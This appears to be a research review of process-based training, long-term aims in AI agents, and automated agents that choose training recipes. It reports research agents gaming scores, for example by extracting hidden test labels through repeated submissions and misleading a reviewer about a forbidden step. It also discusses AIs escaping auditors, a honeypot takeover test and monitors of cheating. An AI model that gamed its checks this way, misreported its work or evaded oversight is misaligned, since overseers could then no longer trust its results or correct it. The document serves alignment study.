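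Nobody tested whether the model cares what happens to a customer after the conversation ends, and these results don't suggest that it does. The researchers attribute the transfer to realistic and varied tasks, but this remains a hypothesis because they trained one model and didn't compare Corecraft with a simpler environment.

Corecraft also used outcome rewards, since the model was graded on its final response and that grade was applied to the whole attempt. Testing whether short-horizon training transfers equally well would require training copies of one model on the same tasks, some with rewards for final responses and others with an evaluator's score for each step, and then testing them all on longer tasks. Neither Mehta and colleagues nor Sinha and colleagues made that comparison.

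### Can next-step audits produce long-term aims?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that a model could acquire long-term aims even if training evaluated only its next step. He was responding to a version of process-based training favoured by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In this version, an AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world and then proposes a step. In a random sample of cases, an auditor compares the proposal with alternatives before anyone carries it out. Training adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal.

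In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes accepts that this prevents one way an AI could become dangerous. Training wouldn't reinforce small, unnoticed grabs for money or access, so the agent wouldn't grow bolder and better at them.

Byrnes worries about another route. To do well in an audit, the AI has to predict what the auditor will think, which depends partly on what she expects to happen later. An AI that forecasts the future well will therefore tend to score well. Its forecasts of good results will be correlated with reward, so Byrnes expects it to end up wanting some of those results for their own sake.

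Training might not remove such a desire, as a hypothetical case shows. An auditor compares proposals in pairs, and in 97 of 100 audits she prefers the one more likely to lead to a working program. An AI that wants only a working program, and can tell which proposal leads to one, will do well in those 97 audits. Training corrects it in the other three and may teach it to defer to the auditor in similar cases, but the 97 agreements keep strengthening its desire for a working program. As Byrnes puts it, "next-step training incentives are reinforcing longer-term desires, not removing them".

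He concedes that training would discourage an AI from giving up reward now for something it wants later. The danger comes when the AI meets a situation unlike anything in training, such as a chance to escape its auditors permanently. If it is capable enough to succeed on the first attempt, no later audit can correct it. MONA's incentive theorem doesn't rule this out. The theorem describes which results the training objective rewards, and a model can earn those rewards while wanting something else.

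The argument depends on two assumptions that may not hold for today's agents. Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will resemble his picture of how the human brain learns, with one part that chooses actions, another that learns to predict reward, and a model of the world for planning. He thinks the first set of desires that explains past rewards tends to stick in such a system. He says his conclusions might not apply to language models. He also assumes that the AI thinks a lot within each step, such as an hour of work with notes and an offline copy of the internet. He isn't worried about an AI that thinks only briefly, but doubts it would be much use.

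Byrnes thinks an AI that cared only about its next audit would be bad at long projects. Suppose it is designing an aircraft and could ask a supplier how the bolts are tempered. That may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from many others that sound as sensible. An AI that wanted the aircraft to fly would ask it even if the auditor couldn't see its value. Byrnes doesn't discuss how this could affect the development loop. If some training recipes happened to produce models that cared about finishing the project, those models might do better on long tasks, and a developer choosing by long-task results would tend to keep them.

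Benchmark tuning could in this way favour aims as well as reliability. But the benchmark would reward aims only for results up to the end of the task. On a 300-step repair job, a model with an aim a year away would gain nothing from that aim, and would do worse if it spent any steps on it. Longer aims would have to arise by accident, as an extension of the shorter one.

### Karnofsky's more hopeful view

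Byrnes reports that Karnofsky is more optimistic about what audits can achieve. He also quotes Karnofsky on goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns an unintended goal that fits its training rewards. Karnofsky agreed that this could still happen with process-based training, but thought trouble from it was "noticeably less likely" than trouble from rewarding an AI for pursuing unintended outcomes.

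In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) wrote that rewarding plans for how good they look would drastically reduce one major source of risk, because an AI would no longer gain reward by manipulating events in the world. He classed such systems as limited AI, which would be safer but less useful than the most capable systems. He also warned that even perfectly accurate rewards would not remove the risk, since nobody knows how an AI will generalize from training to real use.

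Karnofsky claims even less in his forum replies to Byrnes, collected in *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*. He wrote that if training doesn't single out unintended behaviour for reinforcement, "there's a chance we won't get it", even when the AI has the opportunity. Byrnes had asked him to imagine Rose, a very clever person whose captors keep her in a box and grade her proposals. If she were out to get them, she would spend her thinking time on escape. Karnofsky answered that this assumes the conclusion, because Rose had aims before the grading began, while his proposal is meant to make dangerous aims less likely to form.

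They also argued about what an AI might do between audits. In Byrnes's example, an AI with internet access breaks into a website to read a textbook on cutting manufacturing costs, then uses what it learned to propose an excellent first step. The auditor sees only the proposal and rewards it, so training reinforces the break-in. Karnofsky suggested restricting what the AI can do while it generates the alternatives for an audit, such as by taking away its browser. A step can thus contain a smaller task that is rewarded for its outcome, and that task can get longer if a developer lengthens the steps to get better proposals.

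Byrnes and Karnofsky disagree partly about what future AI will be like. Byrnes would accept much of Karnofsky's optimism if an AI learned almost everything by imitating human writing and only a tiny part through reinforcement learning, because he would expect it to plan in human ways for human ends. But he doubts that anyone could build a transformative AI that way. Karnofsky thinks his own argument holds even for an AI trained entirely by reinforcement learning, as long as every reward comes from auditing a step. Agents such as Qwen-CUA fall in between, since their training combines imitation with substantial reinforcement learning.

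In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky summarizes Soares's more pessimistic view that there are deep reasons why training an AI to do research that makes a real difference would be dangerous by default. If Soares is right, the danger comes from the ability itself, and switching from outcome rewards to audits would not remove it. On this point, all three rely on argument rather than experiments with models trained by audits alone.

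A model might also learn to care about reward itself over a very short span. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AIs that pursue a high score for each separate action, and others that want to be deployed regardless of the reward they get. Both goals are simple and would fit a wide range of training tasks. An agent that wanted a high score for each action could look just like one with reliable habits as long as the evaluator judged its actions well. An agent that wanted to be deployed would be more worrying in a development loop, because models get released by scoring well on benchmarks. Redwood Research considers such AIs safer in some respects, since people could often satisfy them with few resources and without giving up control.

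### Evidence that would distinguish aims from reliability

Developers could test for planning by changing a requirement that matters only at the end of a task. For example, they might tell the agent at the start that the finished program has to run without an internet connection, and test this only after step 150. If the agent chooses a different software library at step 5 than it would without the requirement, it is probably taking the requirement into account. But it might also be following a rule it learned for offline programs, so developers would also need to try unfamiliar requirements.

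To look for aims beyond the task, developers could offer a model two edits that fix a bug equally well and get the same score from the evaluator, but only one of which would make next month's jobs easier. They would switch which edit had the later benefit. A model with good habits, or one that plans only within the task, should have no reason to follow the benefit when it moves. If a model chose the edit with the later benefit in 130 of 200 trials, chance would be a poor explanation. A harmless habit of being helpful might still explain it, since a considerate programmer also thinks about next month. The developers could test for that by using benefits that matter to the model but not to its users, or by making the model give up some of its score to get them.

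A model might have picked up such a preference from human writing before any reinforcement learning, so finding the preference would not be enough to implicate benchmark tuning. Developers would also have to run the same test on the starting model and on two sets of models trained only on process rewards, one chosen by long-task scores and one chosen at random. If only the models chosen by score showed the preference, the development loop would be the likely source. If both sets showed it and the starting model didn't, Byrnes's explanation would be more plausible. The 2026 incidents in which autonomous agents acted outside their permitted limits can't be used to distinguish between these explanations unless the agents' training excluded outcome rewards.

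A capable model might recognise a test and hide its goals. Karnofsky proposed giving it a reason to reveal them. A company would put the AI in a virtual world it could take over, and promise to spend $10 million running that world before shutting it down, whether or not the AI seized control. An AI seeking control would have something to gain from a takeover, since the company would not penalise it. Karnofsky recognised that an AI might still behave well in the hope of giving later systems a better opportunity.

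Evidence from inside the model would be harder to fake but easy to misread. Researchers might find that a model internally represents forecasts of what will happen a month after the task. By Byrnes's own argument, a model needs such forecasts to predict an auditor's opinion, so finding them would show only that the model can make them. A more telling experiment would change the forecast while leaving the model's estimate of the auditor's score unchanged. If the model then chose a different action, the forecast would be influencing its choices directly. In 2022, Karnofsky thought people had very limited ability to read and change a model's internal states. He also advised developers to consider reserving such methods for testing rather than training against them.

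## What changes when AI agents run the development loop

The arguments that choosing training recipes is only weak optimization, or that reasons guide the choice, mostly depend on people doing the choosing. People can try only a limited number of recipes in a year, and a colleague can ask them why they changed something. In 2026, several research groups had AI agents choose the recipes instead and published what the agents tried.

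A research agent is a language model with tools, much like the agent that repairs the export bug, but its task is to improve another model. Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RSIBench-Data*, describe one round as

$$(D_t, c_t) = \pi(S, H_{<t}), \qquad M_t = \text{Train}(M_0, D_t; c_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the research agent, $S$ is its information about the benchmark and the starting model, and $H_{<t}$ is the record of its earlier attempts. The agent proposes training data $D_t$ and settings $c_t$, and the training program uses them to turn the starting model $M_0$ into a new model $M_t$. The agent then receives the new model's score and transcripts of its work, and proposes the next round. Every round starts from $M_0$, so only the data and settings carry over.

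*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent's decisions on SWE-bench Verified. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a nine-billion-parameter model, and could edit the training data, the training program and the scaffold. It first trained the model on demonstrations of 1,536 successful software repairs, and the model solved 45 of 150 validation tasks. The transcripts showed that the scaffold was starting the wrong copy of Python, and fixing this raised the score to 55 with the same weights. Expanding the data to 4,096 repairs gave 54, and a second pass through the same data gave 68. The agent submitted that version, which solved 53.7% of a hidden test.

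A single run can include both reasoned fixes and hill-climbing. Any programmer could have confirmed the Python fault, but the agent added the second pass only to see whether it would help, and kept it because the score went up.

### Results on long and short tasks

Meng and colleagues ran four research agents on six benchmarks. Each of the 24 runs had up to 16 hours and $500 of training, and the median run produced between four and five usable models. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and its last column counts the agents whose later attempts beat their first.

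| Benchmark | Starting model | Best submitted model | Agents that improved on their first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 12.0 | 46.0 | 1 of 4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (code repair) | 7.0 | 22.0 | 2 of 4 |
| SWE-bench Pro (code repair) | 0.0 | 9.0 | 1 of 4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 1.1 | 20.2 | 3 of 4 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 30.0 | 53.3 | 3 of 4 |
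| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 61.0 | 65.0 | 4 of 4 |

A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 runs. This happened in 7 of 8 runs on the two benchmarks made of short questions, but in only 7 of 16 on the four made of long tasks. With so few runs the difference may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that agents are already good at using long-task results to guide training. In 23 runs the agents continued after reaching their best score. Eighteen of those runs ended with a worse model and the other five only matched the earlier peak, though the agents could still submit the earlier model.

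The models in this experiment learned only by imitating examples, with no reward in the training loop, yet their scores on long coding tasks rose a lot. Selecting attempts by their results can explain little of the rise on SWE-bench Verified, because three of the four agents never beat their first attempt there. The agents could use Claude Opus 4.8 to produce demonstrations, and most of the improvement probably came from imitating a stronger model.

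Meng and colleagues used the same tasks to select a model and to score it officially, so the official scores don't measure performance on new tasks. The scores were also noisy. One selected model fell from 64% to 52% when they retested it on the same 100 science questions.

In a separate trial, an agent running on the model Kimi K2.6 tried to improve Kimi K2.6 itself. Its first scored attempt solved 8% of a set of SWE-bench Pro tasks and later ones reached 21%, but the original model had solved 33%. The agent also trained a version on one very short example, which should have changed almost nothing, but that version scored 22%. Noise or some feature of the set-up must therefore account for part of the gap between the trained versions and the original.

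### Search scores and hidden tests

*VibeTraining-Bench* gives better evidence of how systems perform on new tasks, because a separate program scored each submitted system once, on tasks the research agent had never seen. The starting systems averaged 22.7% over five benchmarks. The versions produced by six research agents averaged between 31% and 38%, and a version trained by human developers averaged 47.3%. On Terminal-Bench, an agent using Kimi K3 reached 22.4%, compared with 20.2% for the human-trained version.

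The agent with the best validation score often didn't have the best test score. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra led on validation but scored only 13.5% on the hidden test. Overfitting could explain this, but the validation tasks also came from a different collection from the test tasks, so a recipe could have suited them better without repeated tuning.

Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, tracked both kinds of score throughout the search. In one experiment, agents chose 384 worked solutions from a pool of 3,840 to train a model with seven billion parameters. The agents could see the model's scores on AIME24, the 2024 edition of the mathematics competition, but not its scores on AIME25, the 2025 edition. Each score was the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 tries.

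Averaged over three runs, the best AIME24 score rose from 45.56% after the first strategies to 54.44% about eleven hours later. The AIME25 score of the selected models peaked at 46.67% and then fell to 41.11%, still above the 33.33% from choosing solutions at random. Ding and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with overfitting to the search score. The evidence is weak, however, because each test has only 30 problems. Across the three runs combined, the rise on AIME24 represents eight more solved problems, and the fall on AIME25 five fewer.

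The experiment also used short mathematics problems, so it can't show how quickly an agent that repairs software for 300 steps might overfit in other ways, such as by learning the quirks of one grader.

### Agents that design rewards and grading rules

The third view turns on how far results determine the rewards, and two of the projects let agents rewrite rewards or grading rules.

In another of Ding and colleagues' experiments, agents designed the reward for a very small model learning to solve mathematics problems. The ordinary reward depended only on the final answer. The strategy that the search selected added a process reward, which scored the quality of the reasoning, but how much this score counted depended on whether other attempts at the same problem were correct. On held-out tests, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 12.5% to about 15%, while the average share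 of correct answers changed little.

An agent has to write its reward as code, so a developer who had banned outcome rewards could have caught this by reading the program. A rule that reward code may not use the result of an attempt is easier to enforce than a rule about what human engineers may have in mind when they write instructions. But the rule about code would not stop an agent from trying fifty versions of a reward that obeys it and keeping the one that produces the best-scoring model.

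*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes one loop of agents inside another. In the inner loop, an agent read a computer science paper and wrote a question with a list of grading criteria. A small model and a much larger one both tried to answer it. For the main training set, the agent kept a question only if the large model averaged at least 65%, the small one scored below 50%, and the gap was at least 20 points. The agent needed between six and seven rounds per accepted question. The small model then trained by reinforcement learning, with the grading criteria as its reward.

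The outer loop rewrote the inner agents' instructions. One agent read transcripts and diagnosed what had gone wrong, a second agent edited the instructions, and the system kept an edited version only if it scored higher on validation papers than the version it came from. The score was the share of questions that separated the two models. It rose from 62.1% to 79.6% over 233 rounds, and the system accepted the edits from 126 of them. An edit with no effect would win close to half of these comparisons by chance, so acceptance is weak evidence that an edit helped. The evidence for the overall gain is stronger, because the researchers evaluated the versions repeatedly.

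One of the accepted changes removed every criterion that subtracted points for errors. Kulikov and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since penalising errors had seemed helpful. But the penalties had often misfired, lowering the large model's scores without separating it better from the small one. A human reviewer might well have rejected the change in advance. Because the criteria serve as rewards, a search that selects them by score can change what a later model learns to avoid.

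The outer loop's score measured short questions rather than a trained model. A developer would have to replace that score with success on long tasks, and train a model in every round, to create the setup that worries safety researchers.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Two studies by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators examined how agents behave when they work for days to improve a score. Both gave the agents AI safety problems, and neither used long agentic tasks as the target.

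In the earlier study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The labels recorded which of two chat answers the weaker model thought people would prefer. The target was the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - s_{\text{weak}}}{s_{\text{strong}} - s_{\text{weak}}}$$

where $s$ is the trained model's accuracy, $s_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak model's accuracy, and $s_{\text{strong}}$ is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong one could get 80%, an accuracy of 75% gives a PGR of 0.75.

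Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They trained with many random seeds and used the luckiest model to teach the next one. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which were correct, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. They extracted hidden test labels one at a time by changing a single answer and resubmitting. If PGR rose, the new answer was right.

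Capping submissions worked only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours. With any looser cap, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. This is evidence against using modest caps to limit what a development loop can learn.

The methods transferred unevenly. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried a third method in Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. Wen, Qiu and colleagues note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

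For the later study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used several benchmarks at once and a much stricter set-up. Their agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each benchmark *b*, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

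$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The target was the geometric mean of this quantity over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gets 40%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero, however well it does on the others. Requiring progress on every benchmark mattered because when the researchers let agents optimize for a single one, the result did not generalize.

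The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models, and the trained models mostly behaved better in Petri, an automated audit in which another model tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns.

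Chen, Wen and Kirchner also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best methods won in all seven categories for which the researchers submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their proposals, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which fairly describes the optimizer's curse. Ten attempts used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. None of these became a winning method. The monitor was a language model, so it may have missed other cases.

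In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had used those audits to guide its search, and they covered only the ten kinds of misbehaviour.

### Does automation make the search stronger?

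The clearest change is the number of trials. In the later Anthropic study, agents usually tested more than 150 methods for each kind of misbehaviour within two days. If one model in a thousand would have a particular habit, the chance of selecting a model with that habit is at most 1.2% when choosing among 12 recipes and at most 15% when choosing among 150. The 15% limit no longer holds once agents revise their recipes in response to results.

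But each of those trials needed only about half an hour on one GPU. Repeating the last reinforcement learning stage for Qwen-CUA 150 times would take more than nine million GPU-hours. Replacing the developer with an agent doesn't reduce the compute each run needs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner similarly say that, in their own subject, failures that appear only after days of agentic work will take many long runs to study, which leaves agents fewer attempts.

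Time is also a constraint. In Ding and colleagues' experiments with a single line of research, training, testing and waiting for computers took 57% to 69% of the total time. Even if the agents had needed no time to think, each line would have run less than twice as fast. A company with enough hardware can still run many lines at once.

For now, the cost of trials and the noise in long-task scores seem to limit the search for better training recipes more than human involvement does. Better predictions could change this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggest looking for short, cheap measurements that predict the results of long experiments, and training models to forecast which changes will work. With a good forecaster, an agent could search thousands of recipes for long-task success and train models with only a few of them.

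### Does it remove the reasons?

An automated loop can accept changes without requiring a stated reason for them. *Autodata* asks for a diagnosis before each edit, but the validation score alone decides whether the edit stays. Wen, Qiu and colleagues still find their agents' ideas understandable, but they expect that optimizing only for results would eventually produce ideas that people can't easily verify, and that science would then be "merely hill-climbing".

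A developer can also require agents to explain their reasoning more fully than people would. Before each training run in Ding and colleagues' system, an agent has to state its hypothesis, the mechanism, the results it expects and what would count against the idea. To keep the analysis from merely confirming the hypothesis, a second agent analyses the results without seeing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner required a short paper describing each method and its motivation, which the agents could not change after seeing the results. A monitor rejected any program that differed materially from its paper. This documentation is cheap when an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the study's human researchers.

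Reasons seem to improve the search, as they did for the agents that had to write predictions before editing a scaffold. Ding and colleagues compared their full system with one where agents saw only scores, past strategies and basic facts about each run. The full system did better on both the search score and the held-out tests, though it beat the best of four alternatives by only two AIME24 problems.

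A case from *VibeTraining-Bench* shows how this can happen. An agent using GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to continue training a partly trained model, but a wrong file path made the program start from random weights. The resulting model solved none of 50 validation tasks. The agent found the mistake and repeated the run with the same data, and the new model solved 12. A search based only on scores would probably have discarded the data.

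If reasons strengthen the search, their value for safety depends on whether someone can reject a change that scores well. No person could carefully review 1,601 methods as fast as the agents produced them, so Anthropic's researchers gave most of the reviewing to a monitor that ran on the same Claude model as the agents. The monitor checked for cheating and for honest descriptions. In principle, it could also reject a recipe that encourages an agent to tamper with tests, but people would then be exercising their judgement when they write the monitor's instructions, and a developer might tune those by results as well.

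Access to scores is easier to control for agents than for people. Human engineers would struggle to avoid learning how their company's last model did on a famous benchmark, but Ding and colleagues' software controls what each agent receives and never passes on held-out results. To keep long-task results from influencing the choice of recipes, a developer could use similar software to show agents only an evaluator's scores for single steps.

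The separation would be incomplete. Agents already know a lot about public benchmarks from their own training, and some agents in the later Anthropic study copied benchmark formats without access to the test examples. The agents that extracted labels did so through the one channel they had permission to use. Someone also has to decide at the end whether to adopt what the agents found, and in Ding and colleagues' design, that person sees the held-out results.

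### How much research AI leads

Laboratories already give agents part of this work, but most of the figures come from the laboratories themselves. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's estimate of 26% in September. Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and used its own models to make the ratings.

From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR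 attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but considered that share very uncertain.

The review was more independent than a company announcement, but Anthropic could censor what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, arguing in part that the details could help others go faster.

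METR also found that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This is compatible with Claude leading a quarter of the work if it mostly leads less important tasks. Neither estimate separates the choice of training recipes from other research, so people may still choose most of the recipes.
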